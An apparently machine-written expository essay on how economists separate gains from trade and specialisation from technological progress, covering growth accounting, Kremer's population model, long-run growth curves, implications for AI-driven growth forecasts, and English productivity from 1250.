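# Separating economic growth from technological progress when measuring the pace of innovation

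## What economists mean by growth, market expansion and technological progress

Economic growth is a rise in what a country, a region or the world produces, while technological progress is a rise in what people know how to produce. Economists and historians often judge the pace of technological progress from growth figures, because output is recorded in tax rolls, customs books and national accounts, whereas knowledge is hard to count. But people can also produce more because a road, a peace treaty or a lower tariff has brought them more customers. They then specialise and trade using existing methods, so attributing the whole rise in output to invention gives the wrong pace of invention.

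### Output, output per person and knowledge

Lesson slides from the Nobel Prize (2025) define growth as an increase in the value of all the goods and services that a country produces, measured by gross domestic product (GDP). If a population doubles and everyone produces as much as before, GDP doubles but nobody is richer, so economists interested in living standards follow output per person. For questions about production, economists often use labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour of work.

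Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, won half of the 2025 economics prize for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The prize in economic sciences 2025*, 2025). His *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* (2004) treats technology as knowledge. Its basic unit is the technique, a set of instructions for making something, like a recipe. Playing, tuning or moving a piano each requires its own technique, while the piano itself is an artefact. Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as everything that at least one of its members knows, so an invention counts as soon as one person has it. How far it then spreads depends on access costs, his term for the time, effort and money it takes others to find and learn the knowledge. On this definition, the pace of innovation is the rate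 at which a society gains new usable knowledge, whether or not many people use it yet.

Knowledge can grow without much effect on output. Medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock, movable type and spectacles, but Mokyr doubts that these raised total production much, because most people farmed and farming methods improved very slowly. According to a popular account of the 2025 prize (Nobel Prize, 2025), important discoveries before the Industrial Revolution came occasionally and sometimes improved lives, but growth always stopped eventually. Output can also grow without much new knowledge. Mokyr attributes the wealth of Imperial Rome and of the medieval Italian and Flemish cities mainly to commerce.

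In his book *The Lever of Riches* (1990) Mokyr distinguished four sources of growth, which a synopsis, Theories About Engineering's *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress*, lists as follows:

- Investment, which gives each worker more tools, buildings and animals to work with.
- Trade, which lets people and regions concentrate on what they do comparatively well.
- Scale, which spreads fixed costs over more users. A lighthouse costs the same whether ten ships pass it or a hundred.
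- New knowledge.

Smithian growth, named after Adam Smith, comes from larger markets, trade and specialisation with known techniques. Mokyr also includes gains from peace, credit, secure property and stronger competition, which pushes producers to adopt the best methods already available. He thinks this kind of growth could continue for decades and even centuries, and that it accounts for most growth before 1750.

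The distinction also matters for future growth, because the four sources have different limits. A second plough adds less to a farmer's harvest than the first did, and a region that already buys and sells everywhere has no new markets to open. Mokyr quotes the standard textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the view that output per person cannot keep growing in the long run without continual advances in technological knowledge.

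### The pin factory and the extent of the market

Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop that made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith reckoned that ten men made upwards of 48,000 pins a day this way, or 4,800 each, whereas an untrained man working alone might not have made twenty. He gave three reasons. Workers become more dexterous at a single task, they lose no time changing tasks, and they think of machines to make their task easier. Smith therefore counted invention among the effects of specialisation.

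Smith concluded that the extent of the market limits the division of labour, and Shropshire credits him with being the first to see that producers can divide labour more finely as their output rises. A workshop where ten pinmakers produce 48,000 pins a day needs enough buyers for them. An isolated village has too few, so one person might make pins on some afternoons and mend pots on others. If a canal connects the village to twenty towns, it can sell enough pins to keep a whole workshop busy, and output per pinmaker rises even though workers elsewhere have long known every operation.

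The American economist Allyn Young applied Smith's rule to whole industries in a 1928 article, *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*. A single workshop has only so many operations to divide, and Young thought the larger gains came when tasks split off into separate trades. In his example, the successors of the early printers include the printers of his own day and the makers of wood pulp, paper, ink, type and printing machinery. Such trades depend on volume. Young observed that nobody makes a hammer to drive one nail. Someone with thousands of nails to drive will want a good hammer, and a country with many such people can support a firm that makes only hammers.

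Each new trade also buys from others. An ink maker needs bottles and a bottle maker needs labels, so specialisation in one trade enlarges the market for another and makes further specialisation worthwhile there. Sandilands (2000) takes Young's central message to be that how far people divide their labour depends largely on how far others have already divided theirs. Young concluded that growth is one of the main causes of growth. If rising output can cause further growth by enlarging the market, a long-run acceleration in output does not by itself show that knowledge was accelerating too.

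### Growth accounting

The standard way to isolate technology in economic data is growth accounting. An economist measures how fast output, capital and labour have grown, works out how much of the output growth the extra capital and labour would explain, and calls the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = gY − a·gK − (1 − a)·gL

Here gY, gK and gL are the yearly growth rates of output, capital and labour, and a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and a is one-third. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of output growth, labour contributes two-thirds of a point, and TFP growth is the remaining 1⅓ points.

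*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. The formula comes from a production function, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The income shares can serve as weights only if firms pay each input what it adds to output at the margin.

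Robert Solow gave the calculation its modern interpretation in 1957. He distinguished movement along a given production function, which occurs when workers get more capital, from a shift in the function, which occurs when the same inputs yield more than before. Applying this to American data for 1909 to 1949, he attributed seven-eighths of the increase in labour productivity to technological change and one-eighth to additional capital. Crafts and Woltjer reviewed the estimates that historians have since made for the advanced economies and judged Solow's famous figure atypical.

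Moses Abramovitz published a similar exercise in 1956, a year before Solow, and was much warier of the result. He called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, since it includes every influence on output that the measured inputs leave out. Crafts and Woltjer write that, besides technology, it may include the movement of inputs to better uses, competition policy, market integration, specialisation, omitted inputs and measurement error. Market integration and specialisation are forms of Smithian growth. Land can be an omitted input. When settlers plough new and better fields, output per worker rises, and an accountant who has not counted the fields will mistake the gain for an advance in technique.

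The size of the residual also depends on how economists measure the inputs. If they simply count workers, the effect of better schooling shows up in TFP. If they weight workers by their wages, so that a trained engineer counts for more than a labourer, most of that effect is counted as labour input instead, and measured TFP growth falls even though the economy has not changed.

The residual can include gains that had little to do with technology, but it can also miss part of what technology contributed, as Abramovitz pointed out in 1993. New technology creates opportunities for investment. A railway company lays track and buys locomotives because someone invented the locomotive, yet the formula assigns the resulting growth largely to capital.

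### Economies of scale inside the residual

The effect of scale can be written down exactly. Suppose that a 1% rise in all inputs raises output by s%. Constant returns mean s = 1, and the pin workshop needs s above 1. The production function becomes

Y = A·(K^a·L^(1−a))^s

where A now stands for technology alone and a is capital's share of costs. Write gX for the growth of combined inputs, a·gK + (1 − a)·gL. Output then grows at gA + s·gX. An accountant who assumes constant returns subtracts only gX, which leaves

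residual = gA + (s − 1)·gX

If inputs grow by 3% a year and returns to scale are s = 1.1, measured TFP grows by 0.3% a year even without technological progress. If inputs shrink, measured TFP growth understates technological progress.

The correction is difficult because s and gA are both unknown. Suppose a country's inputs grow by 3% a year and its residual is 1%. Those numbers fit constant returns with technology growing by 1%, s = 1.2 with technology growing by 0.4%, or s = 1⅓ with no technological progress at all. In most modern economies inputs and knowledge have both risen fairly steadily, so more years of the same data do little to distinguish these cases. An economist needs an episode in which the market or the workforce grew for reasons unrelated to invention, or direct evidence of the techniques people used.

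Economies of scale also distort the weights. If s is above 1 and a firm pays each input the value of its marginal product, its payments total s times the value of its output, and it goes bankrupt. Heal (1998) argues in *The Economics of Increasing Returns* that Smith was wrong to treat the gains from specialisation and the efficiency of competitive markets as parts of one process, because the two are inconsistent. The economies Young described partly avoid this problem because they arise between firms, so each firm can face constant returns while the industry does not. The term (s − 1)·gX is still in the national residual.

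In 1928, the year Young's article on increasing returns appeared, Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published the constant-returns function used in growth accounting (Sandilands, 2009, *Solovian and New Growth Theory*). Solow found in 1957 that it fitted the American figures at least as well as the alternatives he tried, and it is still the usual choice in economic history.

Some researchers have dropped the assumption and estimated scale effects statistically. Crafts and Woltjer describe a study by Crafts and Terence Mills of British and German manufacturing, which allowed for economies of scale, for inputs that firms cannot adjust quickly and for the cost of adjusting the rest. The study found a sizable bias in conventional TFP estimates, which differed between periods and places. Because the bias shifts, it can create an apparent speed-up or slowdown in innovation where none took place, whereas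 a constant bias would not distort comparisons. Robert Inklaar and colleagues likewise found conventional estimates biased for the United States between the wars, when firms had market power and kept workers and machines that they were not fully using.

### Two villages

Trade can raise measured productivity even without economies of scale. For example, suppose two villages have one worker each. A day's work makes 6 loaves or 2 cloths in village A, and 2 loaves or 6 cloths in village B. At first a river separates the villages, and each worker spends half the day on bread and half on cloth. Then someone starts a ferry, so A's worker bakes all day, B's worker weaves all day, and they trade. Together they now make 6 loaves and 6 cloths a day, up from 4 of each, with the same labor and the same techniques.

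| Situation | Village A | Village B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 3 loaves, 1 cloth | 1 loaf, 3 cloths | 4 loaves, 4 cloths |
| Trade, same techniques | 6 loaves | 6 cloths | 6 loaves, 6 cloths |
| No trade, techniques 50% better | 4.5 loaves, 1.5 cloths | 1.5 loaves, 4.5 cloths | 6 loaves, 6 cloths |

With the ferry running, output of both goods is up by half. The two workers work the same hours as before, so growth accounting gives TFP growth of 50% (ignoring the small cost of the ferry), even though neither of them bakes or weaves in a new way.

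In the bottom row of the table, the river still divides the villages, but each has found methods that raise output per hour by half in both trades. Total output and total labour are the same as with the ferry, so an economist could not distinguish the ferry from the inventions using national totals alone. That would require records of who made what, of goods crossing the river, or of the ovens and looms themselves.

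What happens next does depend on whether the gain came from the ferry or from better methods. Once both villages have fully specialised, a second ferry adds nothing, and if the ferry sinks, output falls back to 4 loaves and 4 cloths. Villagers who have instead learned better methods keep them and can teach them to a third village. They also still have the whole gain from trade ahead of them, since a ferry would raise their output from 6 of each good to 9.

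### Why complete records would not settle it

In the village example, we can in principle separate the effects of the ferry from those of the inventions. This is harder in real economies, where market expansion and technological progress tend to cause each other.

A larger market makes invention more profitable. Working out a better oven takes the same effort whether the baker sells 3 loaves a day or 6, but the reward doubles with the sales. Suppose that the ferry comes first, and that A's baker and B's weaver, who now work at one trade all day and sell to both villages, each find a method that raises output by half. Output ends at 9 of each good, up 5 from the original 4. Without the ferry there would have been no trade and no inventions, so the whole gain of 5 depends on it. Without the inventions output would have stopped at 6, so a gain of 3 depends on them. Both figures are correct,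 but they add up to 8 rather than 5 because the gain of 3 depends on both the ferry and the inventions. Dividing the 5 between market expansion and technology therefore requires a convention for assigning that 3.

Invention also enlarges markets. Mokyr lists the improvements that made trade possible, above all better ships, but also better land and river transport, weapons against pirates, knowledge of remote countries and ways of communicating with strangers. He writes that any attempt to separate technology's contribution to growth from that of trade and institutions must allow for these interactions. Trade also spreads knowledge. Skilled workmen migrated along trade routes, and craftsmen took imported goods apart to see how foreigners had made them.

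If a technique is a set of instructions, then a way of organising work, such as the sequence of eighteen operations in a pin workshop, is also a technique, and whoever first devised it added to the stock of knowledge. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) note that researchers have often equated TFP growth with technological innovation, and they contrast this with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's broader definition. He counted opening a new market, gaining a new source of raw materials and reorganising an industry as innovations, along with new goods and new methods of production. By his definition, the ferry is an innovation even if people had run ferries for a thousand years.

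Mokyr's definition of knowledge gives a narrower and more usable test. A change counts as technological progress only if nobody in the society already knew how to make it. The first pin workshop counts, but a copy set up in a second town when a road reaches it does not, even though the town's output per worker may rise just as much. The test is clear in principle, but applying it requires evidence of what particular people knew at particular dates, which for most of history is much scarcer than evidence of prices and wages. The test also leaves out improvements in the goods themselves, which output figures record poorly.

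### Why the question matters for artificial intelligence

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI systems that do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses the conditions under which the process would speed up or fizzle out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, raises the prospect of a century of technological progress in a few years, which presupposes some measure of how much progress a century contains. Proponents cite economic history because growth has sped up enormously before. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, summarises the argument that past jumps make another one, caused by AI, more plausible. She was introducing a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says in its opening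 chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, that he puts little weight on the pattern. Sceptics can cite the growth theory that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Ord describes: new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so explosive growth is harder to achieve. The economists Trammell and Korinek argue that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Much of the dispute is about the returns to research, meaning how many times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If that number is estimated from total factor productivity (TFP), it also reflects everything else in the residual, and to the extent that past TFP growth came from wider markets, the estimated returns to research include gains that merchants and shipowners produced.

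## World population and output since prehistory

World population grew by less than 0.001% a year for most of prehistory, by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth in world output also accelerated. Some researchers infer that growth speeds up further growth, because more people have more ideas and the resulting techniques feed more people. If AI systems can also have ideas, and firms can build them faster than parents raise children, growth might accelerate again. But for most of the past, the record consists of population estimates, and population can grow through specialisation as well as invention.

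### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The best-known model of the cycle, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by Michael Kremer, an economist then at MIT, combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that when techniques improve, population grows until income per person has fallen back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write that better technology led to a "larger, but not significantly richer, population". The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Twice as many people should therefore produce twice as many ideas. Everyone can use each idea, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

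Kremer's equations are short. Land is fixed, so extra workers on the same fields add less and less. Income per person is

y = A·P^(−d)

where A is technology, P is population and d is the share of output that goes to land. Kremer called one-third a generous estimate of d, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work off the land. With d at one-third, eight times as many people using the same techniques would each have half the income. Put the other way round, a doubling of A can support eight times the population.

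Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate gA = h·P, where h is inventiveness per person. Malthus's rule keeps y constant, which requires gA = d·gP. Together these give

gP = (h/d)·P

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted such a curve to population data in 1960 and announced, presumably in jest, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

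Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years, most of them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the model requires. Three other sets of estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the data probably weaken the pattern. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth from that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what the model predicts.

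Kremer admitted that this fit does not separate the effect of population from the effect of existing technology. Inventions might lead to more inventions regardless of how many people there are. If the growth rate of technology (A) rose with the cube of A, population would follow the same curve. Kremer rejected this explanation using modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. This is a good reply to one rival explanation, but it has no bearing on gains from the division of labor, because his equations have no term for them.

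### Adding specialisation to the model

Suppose that a larger population also raises income by letting people specialise. Call the strength of this effect s, and income per person becomes

y = A·P^(s−d)

If s is 0.1, a doubling of population adds about 7% to income through specialisation, before the drag from scarcer land. (This corresponds to returns to scale of 1.1 in the growth-accounting formula.) As long as s is below d, more people still mean lower incomes when techniques stand still, so Malthus's rule still holds y constant. Technology must then have grown at

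gA = (d − s)·gP

By Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, or 106-fold. The amount of technological progress this implies depends heavily on s, here with d at one-third:

| Gain from specialisation (s) | Implied rise in technology, 10,000 BC to 1500 | Implied growth rate of technology, compared with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7-fold | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.0-fold | 70% |
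| 0.2 | 1.9-fold | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 10% |

Every row fits the same population data equally well. Kremer's slope of 0.52 is an estimate of h/(d − s), and he could read it as h/d only because he left specialisation out of his model. If s is zero, a billion people raise technology by about 0.17% a year. If s is 0.1, they raise it by about 0.12%, and specialisation accounts for the remaining 0.05 percentage points.

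If s was the same in every period, accounting for it lowers the estimated pace of invention by the same proportion throughout, and invention still accelerates. But s was probably not constant. Four million foragers in scattered bands had little chance to divide up work, whereas many of the 425 million people alive in 1500 lived within reach of a town, a river or a port. If the gains from specialisation grew over time, Kremer's method overstates later invention more than earlier invention, and some of the acceleration it attributes to technology came from trade.

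When s is larger than d, a larger population raises incomes even if nobody invents anything. Once population is large enough for income to exceed subsistence, growth accelerates even with A fixed. Population growth raises income, and higher income makes population grow faster, as long as richer parents have more surviving children.

Evidence on living standards counts against a very large s before 1800. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones 1999) starts from the observation that average living standards rose very little for thousands of years, although population and technology both rose a great deal. If s had been far above d, a hundredfold rise in population would have made people visibly richer. But a small excess would be hard to detect. With s at 0.4 and d at one-third, the 106-fold increase in population raises income by only 36% over 11,500 years, and estimates of ancient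 incomes are not good enough to rule that out. In an industrial economy, land earns a much smaller share of income, so d is lower and even a modest s might exceed it.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares places. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges and left several populations with almost no contact until Europeans arrived. If each region started with similar techniques and a population in proportion to its land, the larger regions should have invented more and ended up more crowded. They did, by Kremer's figures for about 1500:

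| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer judged the levels of technology to fall in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. On Flinders Island, which is near Tasmania and much smaller, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

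Four regions are a very small sample, and they differ in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming as well as in size. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to assume a slope about six times the one in his population regression, and even then the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. He attributed part of the gap to uncertain starting populations and differences in land quality.

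Density has the same ambiguity as world population, because a larger region also has a larger market. Differences in tools are better evidence. Kremer, drawing on the geographer Jared Diamond, lists things that mainland Australians had and Tasmanians lacked, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles and bone needles. A Tasmanian did not need a large market to make carving a needle worthwhile. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped, which suggests that they lost the knowledge.

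Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd made a similar comparison across ten Pacific island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of tools each society used to gather food from the sea, based on descriptions of life around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship was loose in between, with 19 kinds for 8,000 people in the Trobriand Islands and 22 for 1,500 in Tikopia. Counting tools comes much closer to measuring technology than counting people does, but specialisation can still affect the count. Allyn Young's point about hammers applies to fish hooks, since a large island can support someone who makes a special hook for one kind of fish, while people on a small island may not make one even if somebody there knows how.

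Krist Vaesen and three co-authors disputed the general claim in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argued that the models linking population to technology work only under implausible assumptions and conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Joseph Henrich and colleagues, including Kline and Boyd, replied that the relevant population is everyone who can learn from one another. A mainland band learns from its neighbours, they argued, so the theory should not be tested against the size of the band alone. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept and improved skills better than small ones. The reply is persuasive for isolated islands, but it makes the theory harder to test in Europe and Asia, which account for most of the world's population growth, because nobody knows how many people there could learn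 from one another.

### From headcounts to output

Other researchers have fitted curves to world output, which seems a more direct measure than population of what people can produce. For the distant past, however, the output figures come from the population figures, so a curve fitted to output is not an independent check on one fitted to population. DeLong (1998), who constructed the first series reaching back a million years, took his early population numbers from Kremer. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong filled in missing incomes using a relation between population growth and output per person that seemed to hold between about 1850 and 1950.

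Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the acceleration came in a few steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time of its own:

- Hunting, in which output doubled every 224,000 years.
- Farming, in which it doubled every 909 years. Farming overtook hunting around 4900 BC.
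- Industry, in which the doubling time is heading for 6.3 years. The transition is so gradual that the model dates its midpoint to 2020.

Hanson's preferred model, which has three modes, had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola. A four-mode alternative fitted almost as well and put the latest doubling time at 15 years, so the data leave both the number of modes and the speed of the current one uncertain. When Hanson applied the method to data ending in 1900, the four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-mode version predicted only 22-fold.

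The modes give little information about what caused the growth. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750 and suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode reflects a new way of spreading knowledge among specialists. Even that explanation combines invention with the division of labour. *Superintelligence Reading Group* points out that many causes of the Industrial Revolution have been proposed, but nobody has found one that explains both transitions and why no other transitions took place.

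David Roodman (2020) returned to a single curve in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assuming that the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model. For any B above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

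His main innovation was to build chance into the model. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so one shock can bring a take-off forward or delay it by millennia. In some of his simulated histories output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

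In a post for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite. When he gave the model only the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its forecasts, and output since 1990 was surprisingly low compared with them. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which a single smooth curve cannot show.

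In the same post, Roodman explains the acceleration with a simple economy that doubles its labour, capital and skills, which doubles its output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, leaving more to invest, and the next round of growth is faster. Roodman therefore says that technology drives the acceleration. This is true in his example because he assumes that a duplicate of the world economy would produce exactly as much as the original. If the two copies could trade and specialise, output would more than double without any new inventions. His B is an estimate of the total feedback from size to growth, so it doesn't separate the effect of new ideas from that of specialisation.

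### Whether the early data can show a curve

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel (2020), who works on AI governance, challenged the claim that growth rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He thinks estimates for the ancient world are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. In his view, Kremer's regression shows only that population growth increased, which everyone already knew. He gathered radiocarbon studies that suggest separate accelerations in different regions as people took up farming.

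Errors in early population estimates can reverse the apparent trend in growth. By Kremer's estimates, population growth slowed from 0.12% a year in the millennium before AD 1 to 0.04% a year in the millennium after. If the true population in AD 1 was half his estimate, growth instead sped up, from 0.05% to 0.11% a year. Errors of that size are plausible for most of the world at that date.

Garfinkel considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but he thinks growth within each era was more likely irregular and hard to describe, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

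Roodman objected in the discussion of the paper that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero gives accelerating growth and a singularity. He also thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer too quickly, because Kremer had checked whether his errors looked random, and a badly wrong curve usually leaves errors that run in the same direction for long stretches. Without an explicit model of the errors, he wrote, nobody can say what it means for one curve to fit better than another. But he was open to the idea of separate jumps, and conceded that with data this bad the mathematics might not add much to verbal argument.

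Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also defended continuous acceleration, made a different case. Most industries he knows of improve fairly steadily as people learn from their work and from each other. A jump in world totals can appear when a small, fast-growing group becomes a large part of the world, even though nothing jumped inside the group. He accepted that nobody has good enough data to know whether growth was already accelerating in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution. (English records are much better, and allow a closer look at productivity before 1870.)

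Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data. The long-run increase in growth is well established, but the shape of the curve before about 1500 is uncertain, and the forecast of an explosion around 2047 depends on that shape. His criticism weakens the broader idea that growth could speed up again less, because a history of sudden jumps would still allow another one.

### Why the acceleration stopped

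Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has roughly halved since. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

In Kremer's fuller model, population growth eventually slows. Births and deaths take time to respond to income, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot keep up and people become richer. At high incomes, they have fewer children. Under the simple version of his invention equation, technology would still grow faster as population rose. That did not happen, so he considered Charles Jones's assumption that ideas become harder to find. Technology then settles at a growth rate proportional to population growth.

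Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives much the same explanation. Before about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. After that, richer families had fewer children, which ended the cycle. Growth has since been roughly constant because the number of researchers has risen while ideas have become harder to find. Roodman is less sure that population explains the steadiness, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at about the same rate. He leaves open whether the past two centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

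Hanson sees no need for a special explanation of the steady growth, since growth is constant within a mode and the world is settling into the industrial mode. In Garfinkel's preferred reading, each era likewise has a ceiling on growth.

Specialisation adds another possibility. When births no longer hold income at subsistence, the equation for income gives

gy = gA + (s − d)·gP

so if s is now above d, slower population growth reduces income growth even when invention continues at the same pace. The effect is small. With s − d at 0.1, a fall in population growth from 2.1% to 1% a year takes about a tenth of a percentage point off the growth of income per person. But population is a poor guide to the size of a modern market, because cheaper transport and lower tariffs can bring in new buyers without a single extra birth.

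### From the historical record to AI

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI could raise the growth of world output above 30% a year by 2100. He argued that AI systems that substitute well for human labour would restore the broken cycle. More ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He also found that many models designed for the steady growth of the past century predict an explosion once machines can replace workers, because capital can then accumulate without running short of labour. He thought explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. A few tasks that resist automation might limit growth in the rest of the economy, and no part of the economy was growing explosively when he wrote. In a survey of growth experts that he consulted, every respondent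 gave a probability of at least 90% that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100, although the survey had not asked them about AI.

Davidson's historical argument treats the old cycle as driven by ideas. If specialisation drove part of it, how much of the cycle carries over to AI depends on what the AI systems do. Millions of AI workers across the whole economy could in principle reproduce both effects, because they would enlarge markets as well as add ideas. AI systems that only do research would add ideas but not the wider trade that came with larger populations. For a forecast of an explosion driven by research alone, the relevant figure is inventiveness per person, h, and estimates of h from the population record are too high whenever s is above zero.

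In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects the next jump in growth to come from machines that can do most human jobs. He argues that because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, cheap substitutes for workers would affect nearly everything, whereas even a spectacular advance in mining or transport would not. He bases the size of the jump on the last two transitions, which made growth about 250 and 60 times as fast. A similar jump would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is shorter than those ratios imply.) Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues more modestly that a history of separate growth modes raises the question of whether a faster one is possible. Two past transitions are enough to raise that question but not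 to support a doubling time given in weeks, since Hanson has only two ratios and the earlier one depends on population guesses for two million years ago.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson in 2008, expects an explosion for reasons that depend little on these curves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he asked how much extra intelligence a mind could gain by working on its own design. Farming and industry both spread among people whose brains stayed much the same, so in his view their growth rates are weak evidence of what would follow if the brains themselves improved. He thought that a single AI project might pull far ahead of everyone else, whereas Hanson expected progress to come from many firms and machines trading with each other, as it had before. They disagree partly because Hanson doubts that one system could do without the division of labour that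 produced earlier growth, while Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable one could do most of the work itself. Data on world population and output cannot settle this, because the people who produced that record all had human brains and traded with one another.

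## England, 1250 to 1870

Recent estimates date the start of sustained productivity growth in England to about 1600, more than 150 years before the spinning machines and steam engines of the Industrial Revolution. During the Industrial Revolution, productivity grew more slowly than its famous inventions would suggest. Both findings make it hard to infer the pace of innovation from productivity figures, because much of the early growth may have come from trade and the later figures may leave out much of the invention.

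### Measuring productivity without national accounts

Nobody compiled national accounts in medieval England, so historians work from the papers that landlords, churches and tax collectors left behind. One approach is to reconstruct output, and Broadberry and Zhai explain that British and Dutch records are rich enough to add up production sector by sector. For countries with thinner records, historians estimate food output from population, wages and prices, and assume that the rest of the economy grew in line with the towns. This second method may give a fair estimate of output, but it cannot help separate specialisation from invention, because urban growth automatically raises the estimate.

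Another approach starts from incomes. Everything an economy produces ends up as somebody's wages, rent or profit. If the same workers, fields and tools produce 10% more, then wages, rents and profit rates must rise by 10% on average, after inflation. TFP growth can therefore be written as

TFP growth = sL·gw + sN·gr + sK·gπ

where gw, gr and gπ are the growth rates of real wages, land rents and the rate of profit, and sL, sN and sK are the shares of national income that go to labour, land and capital. Gregory Clark used this method to build a series for England that starts in 1209. It implied that productivity in the mid-nineteenth century was no higher than in the fifteenth, and its swings were so large that Clark himself called them inexplicable unless they were measurement error.

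Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, relied mainly on daily wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. In their simplest model, land is fixed and the real daily wage is

W = c·A·L^(−α)

where A is productivity, L is the number of workers, c is a constant and α measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows. This is Kremer's income equation with the wage in place of income per person. Anyone who knows α can use wages and population to work out A. Suppose α is 0.7 and population rises by 40% while the wage stays the same. With unchanged productivity the wage would have fallen, so productivity must have risen, in this case by 27%.

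To estimate α, they used the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages or techniques. They compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gave an α of 0.70, so halving the population would raise the daily wage by 62% without any new techniques.

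Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which a fixed stock of techniques and markets cannot explain.

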